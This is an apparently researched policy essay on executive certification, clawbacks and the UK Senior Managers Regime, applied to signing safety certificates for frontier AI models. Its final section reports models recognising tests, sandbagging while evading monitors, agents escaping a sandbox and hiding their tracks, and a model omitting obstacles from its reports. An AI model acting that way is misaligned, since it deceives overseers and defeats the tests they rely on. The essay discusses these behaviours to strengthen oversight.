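Section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a clawback, the recovery of pay an executive has already received, when a listed company has to correct its accounts because of misconduct. The chief executive and chief financial officer must repay any bonus, incentive pay or share-based pay they received in the 12 months after the company first published the wrong figures, along with any profits from selling its shares in that period.

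The act doesn't specify whose misconduct counts. In 2009 the SEC sued Maynard Jenkins, the former chief executive of the car parts retailer CSK Auto, without accusing him of any wrongdoing. It was the first such case, and he eventually returned $2.8 million, according to Cooley's *SEC Obtains $2.8 Million Faultless Clawback from CEO Under Sarbanes-Oxley Section 304*. The Ninth Circuit adopted the SEC's interpretation in SEC v. Jensen, the Basin Water case. Under that ruling, according to FindLaw (2016), the officers may have to repay even if others at the company were responsible for the misconduct.

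Courts have held that only the SEC can enforce section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, so recoveries depend on which cases it pursues. SEC Actions' *The Second Circuit Bolsters the SEC's View of SOX 304* contrasts two cases from 2010. Walden O'Dell, the former chairman of the cash machine maker Diebold, settled a section 304 claim without a finding of personal misconduct, but the SEC did not use the section when it settled fraud charges against Michael Dell and his computer company. The amounts recovered vary widely. In 2007 William McGuire, the former head of the insurer UnitedHealth, agreed to return about $448 million in pay after the SEC accused him of backdating stock options.

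The share price of DHB Industries, a body armour maker, collapsed in 2005 after reports that its armour contained a material that deteriorated quickly, and shareholders sued. In a settlement, DHB tried to protect its former chief executive, David Brooks, and its former finance chief by promising to reimburse them for anything they had to repay under section 304. The SEC was seeking $186 million from Brooks.

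A trial judge approved the deal, but the Second Circuit threw out that approval in *In re DHB Industries* (2010). It reasoned that Congress had let only the SEC grant exemptions, and that the officers would suffer no penalty if the company reimbursed them for whatever they paid. Section 145 did not make the arrangement valid, because a state law that permits indemnification does not override a federal law that forbids it.

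### Clawbacks without misconduct

The SEC's rule 10D-1, adopted in 2022, requires listed companies to recover excess pay from executives themselves, even if nobody did anything wrong. Under the SEC's *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation*, a company that must correct its accounts recovers the difference between what executives received over the previous three fiscal years and what they would have received under the corrected figures. For example, if a $10 million bonus should have been $7 million, the executive owes $3 million, even if she has already paid tax on it.

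The SEC clawback rule applies even to an error that was immaterial in the old accounts if correcting it now, or leaving it uncorrected, would materially distort the current ones (Mayer Brown, 2022). Latham & Watkins' *Is the SEC Clawback Rule Unlawful* argues that covering such errors goes further than Congress authorised.

Under the SEC's clawback rule, a company may not indemnify an executive for the pay she loses. LexBlog quotes the SEC's reason, that many of the rule's benefits depend on executives changing their behaviour because their pay is at risk. The SEC also reads the rule as barring the company from buying insurance for her, though The National Law Review's *Has The SEC Conflated Indemnification And Insurance?* (2022) points out that the rule's text never mentions insurance. According to The D&O Diary's *Insurance Implications of the SEC's New Compensation Clawback Rules* (2022),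 an executive may be able to buy a policy with her own money. Such a policy would still weaken the incentive.

Neither clawback would apply to the chief executive who signed the false safety certificate unless the company also had to correct its accounts. Even then, Rule 10D-1 covers only pay that depends on financial measures, such as profit or share price, so it would not cover a bonus for launching a model on time.

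An AI law would need its own trigger for clawbacks. A regulator's finding that a certificate was materially false would be a better trigger than a company's correction of the certificate, which would give executives a reason to resist correcting anything. The clawback should be smaller for a signer who reported the error promptly.

### Fines and bonuses in British banking

British financial regulators forbid a firm from paying a fine they impose on one of its employees or directors, and from insuring anyone against such a fine. Carlos Abarca, TSB's former technology chief, therefore had to pay his £81,620 fine himself. Insurance can still cover the cost of a defence.

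Banks must also hold back a large part of a senior banker's bonus for several years. If misconduct or a serious failure comes to light, they can cancel the unpaid part, which is much easier than suing someone who may have spent the money. For at least seven years after awarding a bonus, they can also reclaim what they have already paid. In October 2025 the regulators shortened the longest wait for senior bankers' bonuses from eight years to four, which leaves less unpaid money to cancel.

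Lost pay can far exceed a fine. After the regulator ruled on the misleading letter about Jes Staley's relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, Barclays said in 2023 that he would lose £17.8 million in bonuses and shares. That was about 16 times the £1.1 million fine that a tribunal later set. American banks can do the same if their contracts allow it. Wells Fargo's board cancelled or reclaimed about $69 million of former chief executive John Stumpf's pay after staff had opened millions of accounts that customers had not requested.

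### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose an AI executive will receive a $10 million bonus if she signs a false certificate and the model launches on time. Suppose also that a regulator has a 5% chance of discovering the falsehood and imposing a $2 million penalty. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real chance of discovery.

| Arrangement | Loss if the regulator discovers it | Expected loss |
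|---|---|---|
| The company pays the penalty | $0 | $0 |
| She pays the penalty | $2 million | 5% × $2 million = $100,000 |
| She pays the penalty and returns the bonus | $12 million | 5% × $12 million = $600,000 |

A clawback multiplies her expected loss by six without raising the fine, but $600,000 is still far too little to deter her if refusing to sign would cost her the whole bonus. The chance of discovery would have to reach about 83% for her expected loss to equal the $10 million bonus. With the fine alone, she would be $8 million better off signing even if discovery were certain.

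The result changes if being honest only delays the bonus. Suppose the team needs three months to fix the safeguards, after which she can sign truthfully and collect the same $10 million. At an interest rate of 5% a year, waiting costs her about $125,000. That is slightly more than the $100,000 she would expect to lose by signing falsely if the penalty were the only risk, but far less than the $600,000 she would expect to lose with a clawback. A clawback therefore works much better if the company doesn't tie the bonus to a launch date.

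The example leaves out prison, which her company cannot take on for her, as well as a ban from the industry and damage to her reputation. If a ban would cost her $20 million in future earnings, a 5% chance of one adds $1 million to her expected loss, more than the penalty and clawback add together. A small chance of losing $12 million would worry most people more than the expected loss suggests. She may also care about the people the model could hurt.

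### Why founders are different

The $2 million penalty and having to return a bonus may hardly matter to a founder. If she owns 10% of a developer worth $800 billion and an on-time launch raises its value by 1%, her stake gains $800 million.

Her shares also expose her to losses that an ordinary executive would barely notice. If discovery of the false certificate cut the company's value by 10%, she would lose $8 billion, which at the same 5% chance is an expected loss of $400 million. The launch is still worth more to her than the risk here, but a larger fall in the share price or a higher chance of discovery would reverse that. A fine on the company, or a suspension of the model, could therefore influence a founder more than a fine on her personally. But she can't lose more on her shares than they are worth, and a disaster could cost victims much more than the value of the whole company.

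Section 304 deals with part of this problem by reclaiming profits on share sales as well as bonuses, because a founder who sells before the truth comes out avoids the fall in price. A law on AI certificates could likewise reclaim profits from any shares the signer sold in the year after a false certificate. At a private developer, the law would have to cover sales to investors or back to the company, since its shares don't trade on an exchange.

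## Do executives behave differently when they must sign?

Fines and lost bonuses give a signer something to lose. To find out whether they change her behaviour, researchers have used share prices, company accounts, psychology experiments and interviews with bankers. Hardly any of this work measures whether people who must sign make fewer dangerous mistakes, which is what a legislator most wants to know.

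### How investors took the sworn statements of 2002

In June 2002 the SEC ordered the heads of large companies to swear to their recent accounts, most by 14 August. If a sworn statement gave investors new information, the company's share price should have moved when the statement arrived.

Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem tested this on 688 companies in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* and called certification a "non-event", both for companies that certified and for those that did not. Haslem's explanation, quoted in Yeager (2007), *FSU researcher*, was that the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad". Most of the companies that failed to certify were already bankrupt or in well-publicised trouble.

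Chang, Chen and colleagues (2006), in *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers*, studied the same order and found the opposite. Shares in the certifying companies rose more than expected from overall market movements, and the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed, which suggests that traders worried less about what insiders knew. The gains were larger where people had more reason to doubt the accounts, at companies that were under investigation, had used Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, or had booked revenue aggressively.

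Banks might be another such case, since outsiders find it hard to judge the quality of a bank's loans. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2003) compared the shares of 40 banks with an index of bank shares and found a total gain of 0.85% to 1% from certification. Much of the gain came on 31 July, when the first two banks certified. Those two gained more than 2%, and the others rose as well, perhaps because investors expected them to certify too.

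President Bush had signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the day before, so the rise in share prices could have had another cause. Hirtle's comparison group provides some evidence against that, because the next 25 largest banks did not have to swear under the SEC's order and their shares did not rise significantly. Still, 40 banks and one important day are limited evidence for a general conclusion.

All three studies measure how much investors believed the accounts. The executives were mostly swearing to reports they had already filed, so a rise in the share price would not show that anyone had prepared the accounts more carefully.

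### Did the accounts become more honest?

Earnings management means steering reported profits towards a target. A manager can do this on paper, for instance by assuming that fewer customers will fail to pay their bills. She can also change what the company does, such as by cutting research or offering discounts to bring next quarter's sales forward. A certificate on the accounts is mainly a check on the first method, because a company that cuts research can report the cut accurately.

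Cohen, Dey and Lys (2004), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, found that manipulation of earnings through accounting rose steadily from 1987 until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed, then fell significantly. Manipulation through real business decisions declined before the act and increased after it. If they are right, executives shifted from a method that could send them to prison to a legal one that may have cost shareholders more.

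*Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods* disputes the second half of that story. It reports that manipulation through real business decisions and manipulation on paper both fell soon after the reforms. Manipulation through real decisions stayed lower, but paper manipulation later returned to its old level, so the drop that both studies found may have been temporary.

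Researchers can't observe earnings management directly, so they estimate what a company's profits should have been and treat the unexplained difference as a sign of manipulation. Their findings therefore depend on the model they use. The timing also makes the Sarbanes-Oxley Act look more effective than it may have been. Manipulation had been rising for 15 years before the scandals, and executives saw Enron and WorldCom collapse before anyone required them to sign.

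*Do CEO/CFO Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) found that companies whose executives certified voluntarily were less likely to inflate their earnings. But the volunteers were probably more honest to begin with, since honest executives have less to fear from a certificate. This is a worse problem than that of a single date, which the study avoids.

### Finance chiefs who lost their jobs

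A certificate could also work by changing what happens to executives when the accounts turn out to be wrong. A 2009 study by Denton Collins and colleagues found that companies that had to restate their accounts forced out their finance chiefs more often than similar companies that did not. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, finance chiefs forced out this way also had more trouble finding comparable jobs.

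Boards seem to distinguish lies from mistakes. Karen Hennes, Andrew Leone and Brian Miller (2008) sorted restatements into deliberate misreporting and honest error. Roughly half of the chief executives and nearly two-thirds of the finance chiefs at companies that had misreported deliberately left around the time of the restatement. Only about one in ten left after honest errors. This is some evidence against the fear that signers become scapegoats for any mistake. The higher departure rate among finance chiefs is less reassuring, because some may have taken the blame for the chief executive's decisions. A departure also doesn't show who was at fault, and neither study shows how many of those boards were reacting to the signature on the certificate rather than the scandal.

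### Why the certificate's effect is hard to isolate

The certificate came in a package with a new audit regulator, tests of internal controls, stronger audit committees and longer prison sentences for fraud. From the end of August 2002 the top officers of every listed company had to certify, which left no comparable American companies without certificates. The SEC's earlier order covered only companies with revenue above $1.2 billion, which allowed a comparison with smaller companies, but those had to certify within weeks.

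Comparisons with other countries measure the effect of the whole Sarbanes-Oxley Act, not of executive certification alone. Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter, in *Sarbanes-Oxley and Corporate Risk-Taking*, compared American companies with British and Canadian ones from 1994 to 2006. After the act, American companies cut their spending on research and equipment relative to the others, held more cash and had steadier share prices. All three changes were greater at large companies and at those that spent heavily on research. According to Treasury & Risk's *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2007), an earlier version of the study covered 4,239 American and 989 British companies, and the researchers attributed the steadier prices to risk avoidance rather than better governance.

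Bargeron and colleagues acknowledge that some other factor specific to American companies might explain the change, though they know of none. Their explanation also relies mostly on the cost of testing internal controls, which the signature requirement did not create.

*Has Section 404 of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act Discouraged Corporate Investment?* argues that such studies cannot separate the act's effects from those of other events of the time. It compares small companies that had to comply with the rules on internal controls with small companies that did not, and finds no fall in investment among those that did. The study assumes that the rules burden small companies most, so investment at larger ones should not have fallen either. Bargeron and colleagues think the burden is heaviest at large, complex companies, which a sample of small ones cannot test. Executives in both groups of small companies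 signed certificates, so the comparison does not measure the effect of signing.

Frontier AI developers are large and complex and spend heavily on research, so the findings of Bargeron and colleagues are the more relevant warning for them. Whether a drop in a developer's spending would be harmful depends on what it cut.

### Does signing make people honest?

A famous 2012 psychology paper once seemed to show that signing a declaration can make people more honest even without the threat of a penalty. Lisa Shu and colleagues reported that people cheated less if they signed a declaration of honesty at the top of a form, before filling it in, than if they signed at the bottom. In one laboratory experiment, which paid participants for the puzzles they claimed to have solved, 37% of those who signed at the top overclaimed, against 79% of those who signed at the bottom. The paper also described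 a test with an American car insurer, in which customers who signed first reported driving about 10% more miles, although a higher figure could raise their premiums.

In 2020 the same researchers and two new colleagues reported six more experiments on nearly 5,800 people. Moving the signature made no difference. One of the six closely repeated the original laboratory test with more than ten times as many participants.

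The following year the blog Data Colada showed that somebody had fabricated the insurance data. Real drivers' mileages cluster around a typical figure, but in this file every distance from zero to 50,000 miles was about equally common. The journal retracted the paper in September 2021.

These experiments tested where on a form people should sign. Their failure removes an easy argument for a legal certificate, that signing makes people more honest. It does not show that such a certificate is useless, because the experiments did not involve prison, dismissal or a regulator.

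A larger study suggests that an oath's wording matters. In 2024, Janis Zickfeld and colleagues published a study in which 21,506 British and American volunteers played a game where they could evade tax for real money. The study tested 21 versions of an honesty oath. Ten raised compliance by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and the other 11 had no clear effect. Experts consulted beforehand could not reliably pick the best ones. The stakes were small and the volunteers read the oath moments before they could cheat, whereas an executive's lawyers spend weeks on her certificate and she may have signed similar ones many times.

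### People who expect to justify themselves

Research on accountability is closer to an executive's situation. In 1996, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues published experiments in which students and airline pilots performed simulated flight tasks using automated aids that were sometimes wrong. Those who felt accountable for how they used the aids checked them more often and made fewer errors.

This finding is limited because it concerns how accountable the pilots felt. The experimenters also tried to make some pilots accountable, but this did not significantly change their performance. Conscientious pilots may both feel responsible and check their instruments, in which case imposing responsibility on a careless pilot would achieve little. A later experiment by the same group, published in 2000, was more encouraging: students held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer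 such errors.

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed this research in 1999 and concluded that accountability improves thinking mainly when people learn of it before they decide and don't know what their audience wants to hear. People who have to justify a decision they have already made tend to defend it. A certificate due before a launch should therefore do more good than one due a month later, as California's SB 1047 would have required.

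The pilots' problem is now common at AI companies. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and quotes an OpenAI researcher who says he barely looks at raw code any more. An executive who certifies a model's tests may be vouching for software that few people have read.

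Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors question the staff responsible for a piece of work, without letting them use AI to answer. If nobody understands the work, development that depends on it would stop. The paper cites Mosier's result to argue that staff would check more if they expected such an audit. That prediction is reasonable, but it rests on simulated flights, and the paper reports no trial of the audits.

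### What British bankers report and what anyone has measured

The most direct evidence about senior people comes from Britain's Senior Managers Regime. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) drew on surveys of 140 firms and of the PRA's own supervisors, along with interviews and regulatory records. Its main figures differ greatly depending on who supplied them.

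| Measure | Result | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Senior managers who thought the regime had improved behaviour | 94% | Managers, surveyed by their regulator |
| Supervisors who said it helped them hold individuals to account | About 70% | The regulator's staff |
| Bank staff who agreed that senior leaders take responsibility | 58% in 2016, 66% in 2019 | Independent survey by the Banking Standards Board |
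| Reports of disciplinary action against senior managers | 16 in about four and a half years | Firms' notifications to the regulator |
| Candidates for senior posts formally rejected | None, though firms withdrew 98 applications in the last year | The regulator's records |

The managers behind the 94% figure were answering a regulator that can fine them, and many had put work into the regime. The PRA itself advises caution about the survey. Reid adds in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, an article for a professional body, that fewer than a tenth of the firms the regulator covers responded.

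The staff survey is better evidence, because lower-level staff have less reason to flatter their bosses. But the Banking Standards Board first ran the survey in the year the regime began, included a wider range of staff over time and had no comparison group. A rise of eight points in three years might reflect the regime or fading memories of the financial crisis.

The disciplinary reports are the only figure in the table based on specific misconduct. The regulator oversaw about 7,850 senior posts, so 16 reports amount to roughly one a year for every 2,200 posts. The PRA called the number modest. Senior bankers may have behaved very well, or firms may have preferred to let people leave quietly rather than issue formal warnings that they would have to report.

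Pay records are inconclusive. Between 2014 and 2018, firms cut bonuses after nearly 400 serious incidents, but the regulator could not confirm that the regime had added anything to existing pay rules.

Independent researchers have relied on interviews. For *Accountability in UK Financial Services*, Hickman and Brener (2024) interviewed senior people in the industry eight years after the regime began. The journal version, *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context* (Hickman and Brener, 2025), reports that all participants seemed to agree that documentation and accountability had improved, but opinions on culture were divided. Interviewees also thought that firms had gone into "over-drive" in 2016 and that the regulators' attention had since moved on.

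Australia introduced a similar regime for banks in 2018. For *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?*, Sheedy and Canestrari‐Soh (2023) surveyed executives and their subordinates at 15 organisations and interviewed 41 of them. They concluded that the regime made senior executives feel more accountable and encouraged more careful thought. In an earlier article, *Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line*, they noted that the regulator had not yet brought a case under the regime. A regime can apparently change how executives feel before it is used to punish anybody, though the evidence is again mostly what executives and their colleagues say about themselves.

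### Evidence of harm

Defensive paperwork is the best-documented drawback. Hickman and Brener heard that some managers now "lawyer up" or avoid risk, and interviewees described a "cover your back" mentality. A survey by the banks' trade association produced similar criticisms, and UK Finance's *SMCR* reports complaints that firms concentrated on recording decisions instead of looking at their culture as a whole. Some interviewees described these records as the regime's clearest success, and others as its main nuisance. The records help investigators, but nobody has shown that documenting decisions better has improved them.

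Managers may also have become more cautious. The trade association surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 banks and described a real change in attitudes to risk, according to Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks*, though there was less evidence of change among more junior staff. After a financial crisis, most people would consider more caution a benefit.

The fear that good people would refuse senior jobs has the weakest support. As the rules took effect in 2016, Business Recorder's *Bankers jostle to be junior as UK accountability rules kick in* quoted lawyers and compliance experts who said some bankers were avoiding senior posts or playing down their importance. AIMA, a hedge fund trade body, warned of a "brain drain" in *Held to account*. Eight years later, Hickman and Brener were surprised to find a general view that the regime had made little difference to recruitment, although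 it had put off some candidates for non-executive posts. Their interviewees did not support reports that people demanded "danger money" to take senior jobs.

The PRA had no data on people who never applied, so it could neither confirm nor reject the fear that the rules deter candidates. Some firms told it that they struggled to recruit people from information technology and digital services, who were less used to the rules and whose skills were in high demand. AI developers recruit from the same pool, and their senior researchers could usually find a job elsewhere that required no signature.

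Stress is a related worry. In early results from the Australian study, Sheedy found that executives who felt more accountable did not report excessive work stress. Stress was associated with a gap between what the organisation said about risk and what it did.

### A regime with few signers and rare disasters

A law on frontier models might cover half a dozen companies, which would make it nearly impossible to judge by its results. Six companies that each release five models a year would sign 300 certificates in a decade. If, purely for illustration, each release carried a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe and a certificate halved it, the chance of a decade without a catastrophe would be about 74% without certificates and 86% with them. A decade without a catastrophe would be likely in either case, and one catastrophe would not prove that the law had failed.

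Regulators would have to watch for smaller signs of changed behavior, such as how often a signer postponed a launch, asked for a test to be repeated or corrected an earlier statement. They should start counting these before the law takes effect. The British regulators had no comparable record from before 2016, which is one reason they had to ask managers themselves whether managers' behavior had improved.

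The evidence from finance suggests that certification would first bring better records and a burst of effort in the first year or two. The effort might then fade, as Hickman and Brener's interviewees described and one of the earnings management studies found. Executives might also shift risk to areas the certificate did not cover. A developer whose chief executive had to certify every test result could run fewer tests, or use a powerful model internally for longer before releasing it.

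Having few signers changes the pressure on each of them. The chief executive of a small listed company can reasonably expect that nobody will examine her certificate, because the SEC receives thousands. If there were only 30 AI launch certificates a year, a competent regulator could examine every one, and each signer would know it. But signers would seldom see a peer punished, and prosecutors would get little practice.

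A rule's average effect on executives also matters less in a small group. If a rule makes most of Britain's senior bankers somewhat more careful, the banking system becomes safer even if a few ignore it. But among six AI developers, one chief executive who treats the certificate as a formality could release a model that causes a disaster.

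## Can any executive truthfully certify a general-purpose AI model as safe?

Having to sign can make an executive check more carefully, but only if checking would tell her whether the statement is true. If an OpenAI officer had needed to certify on 3 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was safe, she could have read every test result the company had and still not known whether it was, because the tests could not show that.

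### Why tests can't show that a model is safe

A regulator approves a medicine for particular conditions, so its maker can study patients who have them. Nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model in the same way. In *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, Bensinger (2026) reports that OpenAI advertised Astra's skill at tax preparation, game development, architectural rendering, formatting legal memos and apartment hunting. Customers will think of thousands of other uses, and the company can't test uses that nobody has thought of yet.

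The product also keeps changing. According to the change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), within four weeks of launch OpenAI had corrected health scores it published from a misconfigured test and extended the card to two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It had also added "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. These agents have more chances to do harm than a chatbot that answers one question, and a certificate signed on 3 September could hardly have covered them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

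A harder problem is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released by Anthropic in September 2025, called out its testers or refused to answer about 13% of the time, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with suspecting a test, the model misbehaved more often in some cases. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so test awareness explained only part of its good results. But Anthropic could not rule out that test awareness partly explained the model's low rate of deception.

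OpenAI has since met the same problem. It found that when testers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly in a test without the monitors noticing. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of recognising tests, according to OpenAI's November system card, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's own tests suggested that the new model's biological abilities had improved little since GPT-6 Astra, but of the outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found mixed results. Thezvi suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back, but the published results can't confirm this. An officer certifying the model's knowledge of biology would have to choose between these findings.

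The July break-in at Hugging Face was an extreme case of a test going wrong. Bensinger reports that OpenAI's agents tried to cover their tracks. METR, a research organisation that investigated the attack, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra*, "we believe our production safeguards at the time would have prevented" the incident. This is a belief about a hypothetical case, which OpenAI based on further tests.

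Some measurements have also reached their ceiling. METR estimates the length of the longest tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In May 2026 it warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable, and in June it described its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. Astra, which followed Sol, is more capable still. Tests of good behaviour have the same problem. Recent models score almost perfectly on two of OpenAI's sets of tests for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that an agent will read, so OpenAI retired them. Replacing such tests is sensible, but it breaks the comparison with older models.

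Finally, staff at these companies read little of the code that AI now writes for them. An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon wrote that staff have "really no choice but to ask another astra" to read the model's output, according to Bodkin and colleagues. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that other models also had a significant role in supervising Astra's training, a first for an OpenAI model.

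Bodkin and colleagues tried to measure the decline in reviewers' attention in public software projects run by 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, regular contributors' code output rose by a median of 183%. Over roughly the same period, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level on changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% on other changes. Reviewers may have less to say about each line when there are more lines, and private laboratories may work differently, but the trend matches what the laboratories' employees describe.

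### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose a developer runs a model 3,000 times on realistic tasks and sees no serious failures. If the runs are independent and each has probability p of failure, the chance of 3,000 clean runs is (1 − p)^3000, which is 5% when p is about 0.1%. A higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 0.1%.

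After 3,000 tests with no failures, the true failure rate could be anywhere from zero to about 0.1%. A popular model might handle 10 million runs a day, so a 0.1% rate would mean 10,000 failures a day. For large numbers of tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of clean runs, which lets the developer calculate how many more tests it would need to lower the bound.

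| Clean test runs | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures a day at 10 million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 54,000 | 0.0056% | About 560 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 10 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks. Monitors still flagged some serious misbehaviour by Astra, though about half as often as with Sol. A flag doesn't prove harm, but an officer could not have used the simulation to claim a rate as low as the one in the second row.

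The calculation makes two generous assumptions. It treats the runs as independent, but 3,000 slight variations on 30 tasks may provide little more evidence than 30 tests, and 30 clean tests are consistent with a failure rate of almost 10%. It also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. If the model detects the tests and behaves better in them, the bound applies only to its behaviour in tests, and running more tests would not help.

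The risk is greater with an attacker, who can keep trying. On one set of OpenAI's automated prompt injection tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23%. That is a large improvement, but 21 in every 10,000 attempts still succeed. If each attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within 330 tries. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards that may detect someone who tries 330 times. Like Astra's refusal rate for forbidden cyber work, this figure measures performance on OpenAI's own tests, not against real criminals.

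Most of the failures in the table would be minor, and some safeguards might stop them before they did any damage. But even one catastrophic failure would be too many, and no developer can run enough tests to rule one out by counting failures. An officer who wants to claim that a model won't cause a catastrophe needs another kind of evidence.

### Claiming less than "safe"

These arguments rule out a promise that nothing will go wrong, but few other industries make that promise either. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. That claim is easier to defend, but it leaves the company to decide how much risk is acceptable.

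An officer could avoid that problem by certifying that a new model did no worse than its predecessor on a fixed list of tests. Nobody could have signed that for GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, recounts a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI shelved the model after it did worse than its predecessor.

The comparison would also have been awkward for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI did release. It did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its users and developer intend, but it was more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on its work. An officer would have had to list that exception. If a new model is better at recognising tests, thezvi argues, even an equal score suggests that its developer is losing ground. An officer could therefore truthfully certify each new model as no worse than the last while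 the models' behaviour outside the tests deteriorated.

### How nuclear laboratory directors vouch for weapons they can't test

The United States stopped explosive nuclear weapons tests in 1992. The directors of its three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, have assessed the stockpile without such tests every year since the mid-1990s. Congress wrote the procedure into law in 2002. Each director, along with the commander of the country's nuclear forces, reports on whether the weapons remain safe and reliable, and on whether the country needs to resume explosive tests to find out.

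Their evidence starts with more than 1,000 past explosions. The weapons in the stockpile are based on designs that the laboratories tested, and scientists check their computer simulations against the old measurements. They also fire non-nuclear explosives at substitute metals, experiment with amounts of plutonium too small to sustain a chain reaction, and fly missiles with dummy warheads.

Technicians also take some weapons apart each year to look for decay, and for many years the usual sample was 11 of each type. Over two years, that gives about a 90% chance of finding a fault that affects a tenth of the weapons, because 1 − 0.9^22 is about 0.90. This sample is small by the standards of the previous table, but it is still useful because the weapons hardly change, engineers know how the materials age, and a warhead doesn't behave differently when it is inspected.

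The laboratories then compare margins with uncertainties. A modern warhead has two stages, and the first must release enough energy to set off the second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the second stage needs 5 units of energy, the first should deliver 8, and the known sources of error could add up to 1.5. The margin is 3, twice the uncertainty, so the director can be fairly confident. If ageing parts reduced the expected energy to 6, the margin would be 1, less than the uncertainty, and she would have to report this.

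The claim that a nuclear weapon will not go off by accident rests on a different kind of argument. Since 1968 the American standard has been a chance of no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions. Nobody could confirm that by counting accidents, so engineers build in barriers whose physics they understand. One switch opens only on a specific, unusual signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce. Other essential parts are designed to fail early in a fire, so the weapon stops working before the heat can make the switch fail.

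AI developers have no theory that predicts how a model will behave in conditions they haven't tested, and a new model may differ from the old one in ways that weren't obvious from its training. They also can't calculate a safety margin from a saturated test, because it shows only that the model's ability is somewhere above what the test can measure. Astra's hacking abilities had already crossed OpenAI's threshold, so there was no margin, and any confidence had to come from the safeguards.

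But two features of the nuclear procedure would be easy to copy. Each year the directors must state whether their methods are still good enough without explosive tests, and a release certificate could require a similar statement about a developer's evaluations. For Astra, an honest officer would have had to state that one method, reading the model's written reasoning, worked less well than it had for Sol. The law also requires the secretaries of defense and energy to pass the directors' reports to the President unchanged, although they may add comments. The shuttle managers who kept Thiokol's doubts to themselves had no similar duty to pass them on.

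### Arguments that list their assumptions

A safety case can support a certificate in a similar way, by making clear what the claim depends on. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an argument about safety "in a given context". For a general-purpose model, that context has to be narrower than everything customers might do with it.

A safety case might use three arguments to support the claim that Astra will not attack outside systems on its own initiative while customers use it for office work.

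| Argument | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Astra rarely tries | Fewer serious flags than Sol in simulated coding tasks | It behaves the same when it doesn't suspect a test |
| Monitors would catch it | OpenAI monitors all external use of Astra with tools | Astra doesn't hide its intentions from the monitors |
| It could do little damage | Customers limit what it can reach | No new product or customer gives it much wider access |

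The officer can certify that, as far as she knows, the list of assumptions is complete and none of them is false, without certifying that the argument's main claim is true. If an assumption later fails, everyone can see which part of the argument it undermines. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds, and a certificate could work the same way.

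The Hugging Face break-in would have triggered such a rule. Any argument that OpenAI's July test was safe must have assumed that the sandbox, the sealed environment the agents were working in, would hold. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, concluded that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and tests the assumption directly by having teams of its strongest models try to break out of the system.

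In September OpenAI published guidelines that described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and not the release to customers that an officer would certify. By November the company said that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and from there to customers.

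A good safety case can still be wrong. The first two assumptions in the table might fail together, because a model that recognises tests and conceals its reasoning would defeat both the evaluations and the monitors. The developer also chooses which assumptions to list, and is most likely to leave out one that nobody there has thought to question.

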